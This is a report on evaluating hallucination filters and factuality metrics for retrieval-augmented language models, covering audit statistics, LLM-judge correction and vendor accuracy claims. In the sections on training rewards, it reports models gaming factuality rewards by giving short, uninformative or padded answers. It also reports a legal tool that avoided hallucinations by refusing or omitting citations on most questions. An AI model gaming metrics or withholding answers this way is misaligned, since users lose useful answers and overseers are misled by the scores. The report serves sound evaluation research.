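### Why a hallucination score rewards saying less

An empty response gets a perfect score on any measure that only counts unsupported claims, because it contains none. This can matter a lot for conformal factuality filtering, which gives every claim a score and deletes those below a threshold. The developer uses labelled examples to choose the threshold, aiming for a set share of filtered responses, such as 95%, to contain no unsupported claims.

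Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 60 questions from each of three datasets. These are the results for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with the last two rows calculated from the others:

| | No filter | 95% target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with any content left | 100% | 17.2% |
| Fully supported, of answers with content | 65.3% | 89.1% |
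| Fully supported, counting empty answers | 65.3% | 98% |
| Questions that get a fully supported answer with content | 65.3% | 15% |

By the usual measure, the filter raises the share of supported answers from 65% to 98%, but the share of questions that get a non-empty, supported answer falls from 65% to 15%.

A better detector would lose less content. Rehman and Yeh scored claims by how similar their embeddings were to the retrieved passages, a crude test of support. They also had only 30 labelled examples, so the 95% target put the threshold at the highest score that any unsupported claim had received. The loss was smaller on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where 51% of answers kept some content. An earlier experiment with older models, reported in Rehman and Yeh's *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), found a similar range, as 9.7% to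 51.4% of responses kept any content at the same target.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose measures of this loss. These include the share of responses that still contain at least one claim, and whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question. They also calculate sufficiency only for responses that were sufficient before filtering, so that the result doesn't count the generator's failures against the filter.

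Training a model to avoid unsupported claims can create the same incentive. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, rewarded the small model Qwen3-4B only when every sentence in its answer was supported. The share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but the score for how well answers covered a checklist of relevant points fell from 0.459 to 0.334. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that models learned to reduce errors by giving very short or uninformative answers.

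Scores based on the share of supported claims also reward padding. If an answer has ten claims and one is wrong, it is 90% supported. Adding ten obvious truths raises that to 95% but leaves the error in place. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a 2025 experiment on training rewards, rewarding the share of supported claims raised that share by 24.7 percentage points, but the model's answers won only 43.5% of head-to-head comparisons. Adding a reward for detail improved the factuality score further but cut the win rate to 36.9%, because the model added general statements that were true but less relevant. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found such filler in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that produced them.

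Some evaluations now measure completeness alongside hallucination. *AgenticSum* (2026) has a language model rate clinical summaries on both. Wang and colleagues trained a model with rewards for both support and coverage. With a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, rewarding support alone raised the share of fully supported answers from 21% to 51% but cut the coverage score from 0.364 to 0.163. Rewarding both gave almost the same share of supported answers, 50%, and raised coverage to 0.457. At least for that model, most of the lost content resulted from rewarding support alone and was not necessary for avoiding errors.

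## Estimating what a filter misses in live use

A company that runs a filter usually logs the responses the filter flags. Reviewers can read these to see what share of the flags were right, which is the filter's precision. They can't calculate recall from the log, because recall also depends on the hallucinations the filter passed, which the log doesn't contain.

### Verification bias

Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose screening test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of 500 patients screened for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients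 with a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if those patients are typical of their groups, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan's recall is only 57%.

Precision isn't affected in the same way. According to the medical review *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a test's predictive values, which include precision, stay unbiased if the decision to check a patient depends only on the test result.

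The bias can also affect research on hallucinations. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, the claim checker ran three times with each of four search set-ups. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 confirmed errors, but the audit covered only claims that at least one run had flagged. By this measure, the twelve runs together have a recall of 100%, because any error they all missed was left out of the count. The paper acknowledges this and reports a separate check of a sample of accepted claims.

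### A two-part audit

To estimate recall, reviewers have to read a random sample of the passed responses as well as the flagged ones. Suppose a filter has checked 10,000 responses (the counts are invented):

| | Flagged | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Reviewed | 300 | 600 |
| Hallucinated, of those reviewed | 120 (40%) | 12 (2%) |
| Estimated hallucinated in total | 400 | 180 |

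The filter caught about 400 hallucinated responses and missed about 180, so its recall is 400 / 580, or 69%. Pooling the reviewed responses would give 120 / 132, or 91%, which is too high because reviewers read 30% of the flagged responses but less than 7% of the passed ones. The passed sample also gives the delivered rate, 2%, without the formula given earlier.

The estimate of 180 misses is based on 12 misses found in a review of 600 passed responses. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 1.1% to 3.5%, or about 100 to 310 misses. This uncertainty alone puts recall anywhere from roughly 56% to 80%, whereas uncertainty about the flagged responses alone would put it between 66% and 72%. Halving the width of the interval for misses would take about 2,400 reviews of passed responses.

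Small samples can greatly overstate a filter's recall. If reviewers had read only 60 passed responses, they would have had a 30% chance of finding no hallucinations and estimating recall at 100%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes the same problem in legal document searches, and warns that people who evaluate their own search have an incentive to keep the sample small. In one of his examples, the search finds 25% of the relevant documents, but recall estimates from samples of 100 found and 100 unfound documents average 31%. He recommends reporting a confidence interval, which he calculates by simulating plausible numbers of relevant documents in each group.

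A sample's advertised margin of error does not apply to recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that "±5% at a 95% confidence level" usually means a random sample of 385 documents. In the audit example, 385 responses drawn from all 10,000 would include about 22 hallucinated ones. If the filter had caught 15 of those, the interval for recall would run from 47% to 84%.

### Choosing which responses to review

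Reviewers can get more from the same number of labels by reading more of the passed responses that the filter nearly flagged. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 passed responses scored close to the threshold, and that 120 of the 180 misses are among them. Reviewers read 200 of these and find 24 hallucinations, then read 400 of the other 8,000 and find 3. They must scale up each group separately:

24 / 200 × 1,000 + 3 / 400 × 8,000 = 120 + 60 = 180

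Without this reweighting, finding 27 hallucinations in 600 reviews would give an estimate of 405 misses. The reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from 920 randomly chosen reviews. Reading 400 responses near the threshold and only 200 of the rest would remove all of that gain in precision, because the estimate for the rest, which is the larger group, would be too uncertain.

Pinterest uses a similar method to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). An item is more likely to be sampled if many people saw it or if a safety model gave it a high risk score. Using the risk score made violating items 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. In a simulation, moderate use of the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%,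 but relying on it too heavily made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with moderate use.

Every response needs some chance of being selected for the audit, however low its score. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) explains that if a model gives low scores to a whole class of positive cases, sampling by score alone can miss that class. For a hallucination filter, the class could be the errors it is worst at detecting, which the audit most needs to find.

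The gain from sampling by score depends on how informative the scores are. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested a method that divides items into groups and then samples by score within each group. It was about nine times as efficient as random sampling for an image classifier with a 1% error rate, but only 1.4 times as efficient for a model predicting loan defaults. On a small cancer dataset, sampling by score without the groups did slightly worse than random sampling.

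In the cardiology study, a second model, GPT-5.4, rechecked 300 accepted claims and disputed 11. A doctor then reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the others without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong, compared with 2 of the 89. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives a miss rate of 3.2%, or about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims, with an interval from 95 to 963. The flagged claims contained 284 real errors, so recall would be about 39%, but anything from 23% to 75% is plausible. That range assumes that the error counts for accepted and flagged claims are comparable, but the doctor judged the accepted claims on clinical correctness, while the audit had checked the flagged ones against the guidelines.

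### Correcting an imperfect judge

An LLM judge can label all 9,000 passed responses cheaply, but its count will include false alarms and leave out errors it misses. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. If the judge flags a share q of the responses, and has recall r and false-positive rate f, the true hallucinated share is:

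θ = (q − f) / (r − f)

Human labels on a sample of responses are used to measure r, the share of hallucinated responses the judge flags, and f, the share of sound responses it flags by mistake. Suppose the filter passes 9,000 responses and the judge flags 585 of them (6.5%), with r = 80% and f = 5%. The corrected share of hallucinated responses is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%, or 180 responses.

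When errors are this rare, the result depends heavily on f, the judge's false-positive rate. The same flags would imply 296 misses if f were 4%, but only 61 if it were 6%. Estimating f to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 human labels on sound responses, three times as many as the audit's whole sample of passed responses. Correcting for this judge's errors would therefore take more human labelling than running the audit without it. A judge that made as few false flags as Claude Opus 4.7 did on peer reviews, where it wrongly flagged 0.3%, would be far more useful.

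The formula becomes unreliable as r approaches f, because a judge that flags sound and hallucinated responses equally often provides no information. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains that the standard error grows in proportion to 1 / (r − f), so with a weak judge, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the estimate. The corrected share can fall below zero or rise above one. According to Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for animal-disease surveys, such a result is inconsistent with the assumed error rates.

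The correction also fails if r and f are measured on responses other than those the filter passed. A judge may catch 80% of hallucinations in general but only 50% of those the filter missed, especially if the judge and the filter work in similar ways. In the example, the judge would then flag 5.9% of passed responses instead of 6.5%, and the corrected estimate would be 108 misses instead of 180. The human-labelled sample should therefore come from the passed responses.

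A company also can't safely reuse the rates for a different generator. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions. The difference r − f was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, where the judge did barely better than guessing. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same rates for both models made the worse model look better, with an interval that excluded a tie.

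Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them. In Fiedler's notation, one version of it is:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all responses − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose humans find hallucinations in 2% of the 600 passed responses they read. The judge flags 7% of those 600 but 6.5% of all 9,000, so the sample probably has a slightly higher rate of hallucinations than the rest. The weight λ depends on how strongly the judge's labels correlate with the human ones, and here the best value is about 0.24. The estimate becomes 2% + 0.24 × (6.5% − 7%) ≈ 1.9%.

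A poor judge distorts the estimate less here than in the Rogan-Gladen formula, because λ shrinks towards zero and the result falls back on the human estimate. But a poor judge also adds less precision than a good one. By the method's usual variance formula, the judge with 80% recall and 5% false positives adds as much precision as about 130 human reviews on top of the original 600. A judge with 85% recall and 0.3% false positives would add as much as about 1,500.

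Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the same traffic that it measures. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen formula remains valid when hallucinations become more or less common, as long as r and f stay the same. Very small samples are also a problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a statistical tool that requires at least 15 labelled items, but if 2% of responses contain hallucinations, a sample of 15 would usually include none.

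### Errors that reviewers overlook

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, measured how much first reviewers overlook in 541 chatbot responses to medical questions. They were studying factual errors, so reviewers judged the responses against medical knowledge rather than a supplied source.

The reviewers were medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers. They marked errors section by section, and GPT-5 then checked the same sections. Medical experts and fact-checkers separately adjudicated 834 sections, nearly all of them cases where the reviewers disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

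A typical first reviewer caught 21% of the errors in the medical experts' final labels and 20% of those in the fact-checkers'. The overlooked errors were not all trivial, since the experts reported a major error in 35% of their initial verdicts on the adjudicated sections. GPT-5 caught 71% and 80% respectively, but these figures favour it because its findings helped decide which sections went to adjudication. Fresh runs of GPT-5 typically caught 67% and 74%. All these recall figures are probably too high, because adjudicators didn't check sections that everyone had passed, apart from some with planted errors.

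Incomplete labels made GPT-5's precision look far too low. It was 2% when Cecil and Freedman scored the model only on sections where the first reviewers all agreed, and 90% with the adjudicated labels. But adjudication didn't resolve every disagreement, since pairs of medical experts agreed on 81% of the sections they both judged, and pairs of fact-checkers on only 67%.

Reviewing is easier with the source at hand, so the 20% shouldn't be applied to a RAG audit. But even with the sources, RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors. In the audit example, if reviewers noticed every hallucination in the flagged responses but only half of those in the passed ones, the filter would actually have missed 360, and its recall would be 53% instead of 69%. If they overlooked half in both groups, recall would still be 69%, but the delivered rate would be 4% instead of 2%.

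Reviewers are likely to read a response more carefully if they know the filter flagged it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks more accurate than it is when positive cases get a better reference test than negative ones. A company can reduce this risk by mixing flagged and passed responses in one queue and hiding which ones the filter flagged.

### Planted errors, complaints and randomised comparisons

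A company can also plant errors in sound responses and count how many the filter catches. This measures recall on those errors and quickly shows whether an update has broken the filter. The errors need to matter, so *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which plants errors in medical answers, doesn't treat casual advice to drink "6 to 8 glasses of water a day" as a suitable place for a dosage error. Planted errors can be easier to detect than natural ones, and they don't measure how many natural errors get through. Planting errors in the reviewers' queue tests the reviewers too. If they find 15 of 20, they are probably missing at least a quarter of the real errors.

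User complaints show that particular errors got through and sometimes what harm they did. They don't show how often errors get through, because users complain only about errors they notice. At Pinterest, the measured share of views that went to content that broke its rules correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. A fall in complaints could mean that the filter has improved, or that users have stopped relying on the system.

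In a randomised comparison, the company turns the filter off for a random group of users, and reviewers label responses from both groups without knowing which is which. The unfiltered group gives the base rate of hallucination, and the filtered group gives the delivered rate. If reviewers found hallucinations in 58 of 1,000 unfiltered responses and 20 of 1,000 filtered ones, the filter would have cut the rate by an estimated 66%, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 79%.

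For a filter that only blocks, the two-part audit gives the same information as randomisation without showing users errors the filter would have blocked. Randomisation is more useful when the filter rewrites or regenerates text, because it measures the whole effect, including any new errors. It can also measure how users react, for example whether they rephrase a blocked question until an answer gets through. To measure those reactions, the company has to randomise users rather than single responses. Turning off a filter on medical advice may be unacceptable, even for a small group.

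### Why the results expire

An estimate of recall applies only to the system that produced the responses. A new generator may make fewer but subtler errors, which would lower both the base rate and recall. A new retriever may return longer passages or more passages that lack the answer, and new documents may conflict with old ones. The filter can also change if it relies on a model that the provider updates.

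The share of responses the filter flags is easy to track and works as a warning sign, since a jump from 10% to 15% means something has changed. But a steady share doesn't mean recall is steady, because extra false alarms can offset extra misses.

Repeating a small audit may not reveal a decline either. If reviewers found 12 hallucinations in 600 passed responses one month and 20 in 600 the next, the estimated number of misses would rise by two thirds, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Dobi and colleagues have an LLM label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day, depending on the policy, to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%. They also send a random subsample to human reviewers to check the labelling model for drift. A company that can afford only a few hundred reviews should run a new audit whenever it changes the generator, the retriever or a large part of its documents, rather than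 wait for its audit figures to change.

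## What vendors' reduction figures establish

A company choosing a filter has no audit results of its own yet, so it has to start with the vendor's figures. AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024) gives its figure in one line of a feature list: "Filters over 75% hallucinated responses for RAG and summarization workloads."

### What AWS published about the 75%

AWS's figure is for whole responses in retrieval-augmented generation and summarisation, and AWS defines grounding according to the strict faithfulness rule. The 75% is most naturally read as recall, meaning that the filter blocked more than three quarters of the hallucinated responses in some test.

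AWS doesn't say how many responses that test used, which models wrote them or who labelled them. It also doesn't give the threshold, the false-positive rate or the base rate. None of this is in the user guide or on the current product page, and AWS doesn't appear to have published the method elsewhere.

Without the threshold, a customer can't tell which setting gives 75% recall. AWS's examples use grounding thresholds of 0.85 and 0.7, but it's unclear whether either gives that recall. The missing false-positive rate is just as serious, because recall alone doesn't show whether a filter does better than blocking responses at random.

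The figure is still believable. The Leiden detector reached a recall of 78.5% on RAGTruth, and AWS's check may have done about as well on a similar test. But the figure dates from 2024, when the models on Bedrock, AWS's platform for running AI models, included Claude 3 and Llama 3, according to VentureBeat's *AWS makes Guardrails a standalone API as it updates Bedrock*. Newer models probably make subtler errors. AWS also now offers two versions of the check, and the figure may not describe either.

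### How reporters changed the figure

SiliconANGLE (2024) kept AWS's meaning and reported that the check can filter more than 75% of hallucinated responses. VentureBeat kept "more than 75 percent" but made it a share of hallucinations instead of hallucinated responses. Tech Brew's *Amazon's new safeguards aim to cut down on AI fictions* changed the claim to say that the tool can cut "as much as 75% of hallucinations".

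AWS's figure of "over 75%" is a minimum, while Tech Brew's "as much as 75%" is a maximum. If the filter catches 80% of hallucinated responses, only AWS's figure is correct, and if it catches 60%, only Tech Brew's is.

Counting hallucinations instead of responses can change the figure even more. Suppose 100 responses contain hallucinations and the filter blocks 75 of them. If each blocked response has one hallucination and each of the other 25 has five, the filter has removed 75 of 200 hallucinations, or 38%. If the blocked responses have five each and the others have one each, it has removed 375 of 400, or 94%.

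### The 99% figure

In April 2026, AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, didn't mention the 75% figure. It still described the grounding check, but it led with a different feature, Automated Reasoning checks, which AWS said identified correct responses "with up to 99% accuracy". AWS repeated the 99% figure in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*. The two figures describe different features and probably use different measures, so they don't show that AWS's filter improved from 75% to 99%.

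Automated Reasoning checks compare an answer with a set of rules instead of retrieved text. The customer uploads a policy document, and language models translate it into variables and logical rules, which the customer can correct. Language models then translate each question and the chatbot's answer into the same variables, and a logic program works out whether the answer follows from the rules. AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* gives the example of an airline that accepts spelling corrections to a ticket only by email, within 24 hours of purchase. A chatbot tells a passenger that they can change the name at any time, even at the airport. The check marks the answer "invalid" and identifies the rule it breaks.

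The check can also catch an answer that is true only under an unstated assumption. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, mostly AWS researchers) gives the example of a senior who has $35.40 and wants to visit a park in the low season. The chatbot says this isn't enough, which looks right because the visit costs $35.75 after the 40% senior discount, processing fee and tax. But visitors can buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission. Using credits limits the discount to 25%, but $15 of credit still brings the total down to $35.34. The check reports that the chatbot's answer could be true or false depending on whether the visitor uses credits, while two Claude models from 2025 approved the answer.

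This is useful, but narrower than checking a RAG response. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a "valid" result covers only the statements that the policy's variables capture. In the guide's example, a student says they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The check may approve this if no variable records whether the note is real. The check also works only in English and doesn't block anything itself, so the developer has to decide what to do with each result.

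### What 99% measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) gives the figure as "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". The longer launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), calls it verification accuracy. Neither describes a test that produced the figure.

The likeliest basis is a measure that An and colleagues call soundness:

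soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all decisions)

The link between the paper and the August 2025 announcements isn't certain, because the paper's first version (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) appeared three months later. But the paper reports soundness above 99%, and its ordinary accuracy is far lower.

An and colleagues tested the check on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, of which 377 were correct, and ran each pair three times. That gave 1,689 decisions, 1,131 on correct answers and 558 on answers that it should not approve. Here are some of the results, with a last row for an imaginary check that rejects everything:

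| Method | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Soundness | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated Reasoning checks | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge, extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 97.1% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| MiniCheck | 195 | 954 | 88.5% | 78.0% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 33.0% |

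AWS's check caught 98% of the wrong answers but approved only 15% of the correct ones, which is a false-positive rate of 85% in the terms used for hallucination filters. (The paper uses "false positive" to mean a wrong answer that the check approves.) A company that showed users only the approved answers would withhold 89% of all answers. Of the 179 it showed, 10 (5.6%) would be wrong, compared with 33% before the check.

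Soundness also depends heavily on how often the chatbot is wrong. If only 1% of its answers were wrong, a check that approved every answer would have a soundness of 99%.

An and colleagues acknowledge that soundness rewards abstention and has to be read together with recall, the share of correct answers approved. They also defend the trade-off, arguing that a chatbot that wrongly promises a customer a refund or an interest-free loan can do more harm than one that passes the question to a person. An answer that the check doesn't approve can also go back to the language model with an explanation. Three rounds of this raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46% on six businesses' policies, which people had helped to refine. On the main test set, whose policies nobody had refined, ten rounds raised it from 10.5% to only 23.6%.

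Most of the wrong answers in the test were synthetic. An and colleagues made them by removing a condition from a correct answer, reversing its claim or merging contradictory conditions. They acknowledge that real models may make different mistakes. So "up to 99% accuracy" probably means the check seldom approves a wrong answer of this kind, and it is not an estimate of how many hallucinations a RAG system would deliver.

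### Blue Guardrails' comparison

Blue Guardrails included AWS's grounding check in its 2026 comparison of seven detectors. The test used 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centres, each paired with official documents from the European Medicines Agency. Seven language models answered every question, giving 483 responses. The share of responses containing hallucinations ranged from 24% to 65%, presumably depending on the model. If so, the choice of model greatly changes the base rate even when the questions and documents are the same.

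| Detector | Accuracy on whole responses |
| --- | --- |
| Blue Guardrails | 94.4% |
| AWS grounding check | 62.3% |
| RAGAS, with GPT-5.2 as judge | 62.0% |
| Vectara | 53.6% |
| Flag nothing | about 55% |
| Flag everything | about 45% |

Microsoft's and Google's detectors and MiniCheck scored between Vectara and AWS. AWS's check scored highest of the six rivals, but it beat RAGAS by just one or two responses and was only about seven points more accurate than a filter that never flags anything.

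The accuracy figures may understate some rivals' performance. AWS, Vectara and RAGAS return scores, and Blue Guardrails chose the threshold for each that gave the highest F1 on the test data. This inflates their F1 but can lower their accuracy, because F1 can stay high when a filter flags too much. On this test, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.62 but an accuracy of only 45%. If Blue Guardrails had chosen the thresholds for accuracy, all three would have scored at least about 55%, which is the accuracy of flagging nothing.

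Microsoft's score can't be ranked against the others because Blue Guardrails ran Microsoft's service on only 294 of the 483 responses. The service can't take more than 55,000 characters of source text, so the test left out responses with longer sources, which are usually harder to check. A customer with long documents would also want to know that this limit excluded nearly 40% of the responses.

The most doubtful figure is Blue Guardrails' 94.4% on its own benchmark. The company says the annotation was "done and reviewed by humans", but those people could have used the same definition of hallucination as the detector's developers, or seen the detector's output before labelling the responses. The developers could also have used the benchmark responses while improving the product. Any of these would raise the detector's score without making it better on a customer's data.

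When marking unsupported text, Blue Guardrails' detector had a claim-level F1 of 92.3%, while the three rivals that can mark text scored between 22% and 24%. RAGTruth's two annotators agreed on only 78.8% of spans. The measures differ, but a detector that matches human labels this closely has probably learned the annotators' conventions as well as how to find errors. It may still be much better than its rivals, since it uses a language model to check each response against the documents. An outside team would have to label new responses to show how much better.

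The comparison doesn't contradict AWS's 75% either. If 45% of the responses are hallucinated, many combinations of recall and false-positive rate give an accuracy of 62.3%:

| Recall | False-positive rate | Delivered rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 28% | 36% |
| 75% | 48% | 28% |
| 95% | 64% | 10% |

So AWS's check could have caught 75% of the hallucinated responses in this test, but only if it also flagged nearly half of the sound ones. A customer who blocked every flagged response would then lose 60% of all responses, and more than a quarter of the rest would still be hallucinated.

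### Two more comparisons by vendors

Cleanlab sells a detector called the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), which combines a model's assessment of its own answer, the agreement among repeated answers, and word probabilities. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana and Mueller, 2025), published on Cleanlab's website, compared TLM with four other methods on six datasets. It named TLM the best method, or one of the best two, on every dataset. Prometheus, an open model trained to grade text, shared the lead on two datasets, and a plain LLM judge shared it on another two.

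The publisher of the comparison took several steps that make it more credible. It released the code, and it left out results for one competitor, Lynx, on four datasets that Lynx had been trained on. It also added the question to the text given to Vectara's detector because this improved the detector's score. But it counted any incorrect response as a "hallucination", whereas Vectara trained its detector to judge consistency with a source. The publisher also dropped some datasets after finding many annotation errors in them. That may have been justified, but it meant that the publisher chose which datasets to include in its own comparison.

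Sardana and Mueller report AUROC, which allows fair comparison of detectors that use different scales but doesn't measure what share of hallucinations a detector removes. A paper version by Sardana (2025) lists a university affiliation and describes the same experiments. A reader who finds both could easily mistake them for a vendor's test and an independent confirmation.

Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* also ranks the company's own product first. In a column headed "Metric", Guardrails AI's ProvenanceLLM scored 0.766, MiniCheck 0.752, Microsoft 0.648, Vectara 0.632 and Google 0.496. The published breakdown has 693 samples in seven error types, such as wrong names and wrong circumstances, but no count of error-free samples, so a customer can't work out how many false alarms to expect. ProvenanceLLM took about six times as long as MiniCheck, and with 693 samples, its small lead could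 be due to chance.

MiniCheck was a close second in this index but at most 62.3% accurate in Blue Guardrails' test. The scores may be based on different measures, and the test's medical documents are probably much longer than the index's texts, so both scores can be correct for their own data.

All three publishers came first in their own comparisons. This could happen without cheating, because each chose data and a definition it knew well, and a company that tests its product and loses is less likely to publish the result. The comparisons are more informative about products their publishers don't sell, although a publisher has less reason to set those up well.

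### An independent test of legal research tools

Independent researchers can check a vendor's claim if they have access to the product. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three AI tools for legal research, one from LexisNexis and two from Thomson Reuters. A Thomson Reuters executive had said retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" in one of the company's tools, and LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. Magesh and colleagues wrote or adapted most of their 202 questions by hand and registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick any afterwards to make the tools look bad.

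LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 17% of test questions for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. LexisNexis could therefore have accurately advertised 60% fewer hallucinations than GPT-4 in this test, although Lexis+ AI still hallucinated on about one question in six.

LexisNexis's actual claim was true only in the very narrow sense that the linked citations were real. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI gave a wrong answer that linked to a real case by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues point out that, under such a definition, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still be "hallucination-free". They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that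 didn't support it, and as incomplete if it was correct but had no citation.

Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI also had a lower hallucination rate because it gave so many incomplete answers. It refused to answer, or gave no supporting citation, on more than 60% of the questions. It hallucinated on at least 17% of all questions, which is more than two in five of those it answered completely. Lexis+ AI, which answered 65% of the questions accurately, hallucinated in about one in five of its complete answers.

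Magesh and colleagues tested whole products, including the search for legal documents, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of a filter. They also chose questions to expose weaknesses. About a third concerned recent changes or differences between jurisdictions, and 11% rested on a false premise, so lawyers asking routine questions would probably see fewer errors. The products have changed since then, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions. The study is still good evidence that the vendors' claims were too strong when they made them.

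### The case for the vendors

No single figure could describe a filter with an adjustable threshold. A bank and a shop may use the same check at different settings, on different documents and with different generators, so AWS can't predict the recall either will get. Even a fully documented result would apply only to the responses tested. On this view, "over 75%" means only that the check catches most hallucinated responses in some reasonable conditions. AWS tells customers to adjust the thresholds to their own tolerance for errors.

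A filter that misses many errors can also be worth having, because catching even half of a company's hallucinated responses is better than catching none if the company can tolerate the false alarms. AWS's Matt Wood told VentureBeat that the check "materially reduces the chance" of a hallucination reaching the user, a more modest claim than Thomson Reuters's "nearly zero".

Customers can also run their own tests. AWS's check accepts text from any model, including those outside Bedrock, so a company can give it responses that people have already labelled. The consultancy Caylent evaluated the check alongside a custom Claude-based judge for a customer in the legal field. For a company that can afford the labelling, such a test is more informative than any published figure because it uses the company's own documents and generator.

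These are good reasons not to expect one figure to fit everyone, but they don't explain why AWS left out the conditions behind the 75%. AWS must have had a test set, a threshold and some count of false alarms, or it couldn't have chosen a sensible setting. Describing the test and reporting its full results would have taken little extra work, and customers could have judged how closely the test resembled their own use. An and colleagues published this information for Automated Reasoning checks, including the low share of correct answers approved, although their test set isn't public. Independent testing also takes a lot of work, since a company comparing five products would have to set up each one before it could rule any out.

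### Facts needed to compare two products

The table lists what a customer needs to know about a reduction figure, and how much of it AWS has published for each of its two products:

| Fact | Grounding check, "over 75%" | Automated Reasoning checks, 99.4% soundness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | Whole responses | Whole answers |
| What counts as an error | Presumably anything the source doesn't support | Any answer that doesn't follow from the policy |
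| Number of test cases | Not given | 563, each run three times |
| Origin of the errors | Not given | Mostly edits to correct answers |
| Labels | Not given | Human-annotated answers, relabelled according to the edit |
| Threshold | Not given | Three translations of the answer must agree |
| Base rate | Not given | 33% |
| Share of errors caught | Over 75% | 98% |
| Share of sound responses flagged | Not given | 85% |
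| Action on flagged text | Usually blocks the response | Reports the result to the developer |

If a product rewrites flagged text, the vendor also needs to report how often the rewriting introduces new errors. If the product couldn't process some test cases, the vendor needs to say how many and whether it counted them as misses. Each figure needs a date and the model versions used, because detectors and generators change.

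Even complete sets of such facts from two vendors wouldn't show which product is better if the vendors had used different tests. A comparison has to run both products on the same responses and score them against the same labels, preferably ones that neither vendor made, with thresholds set beforehand to give the same false-positive rate.
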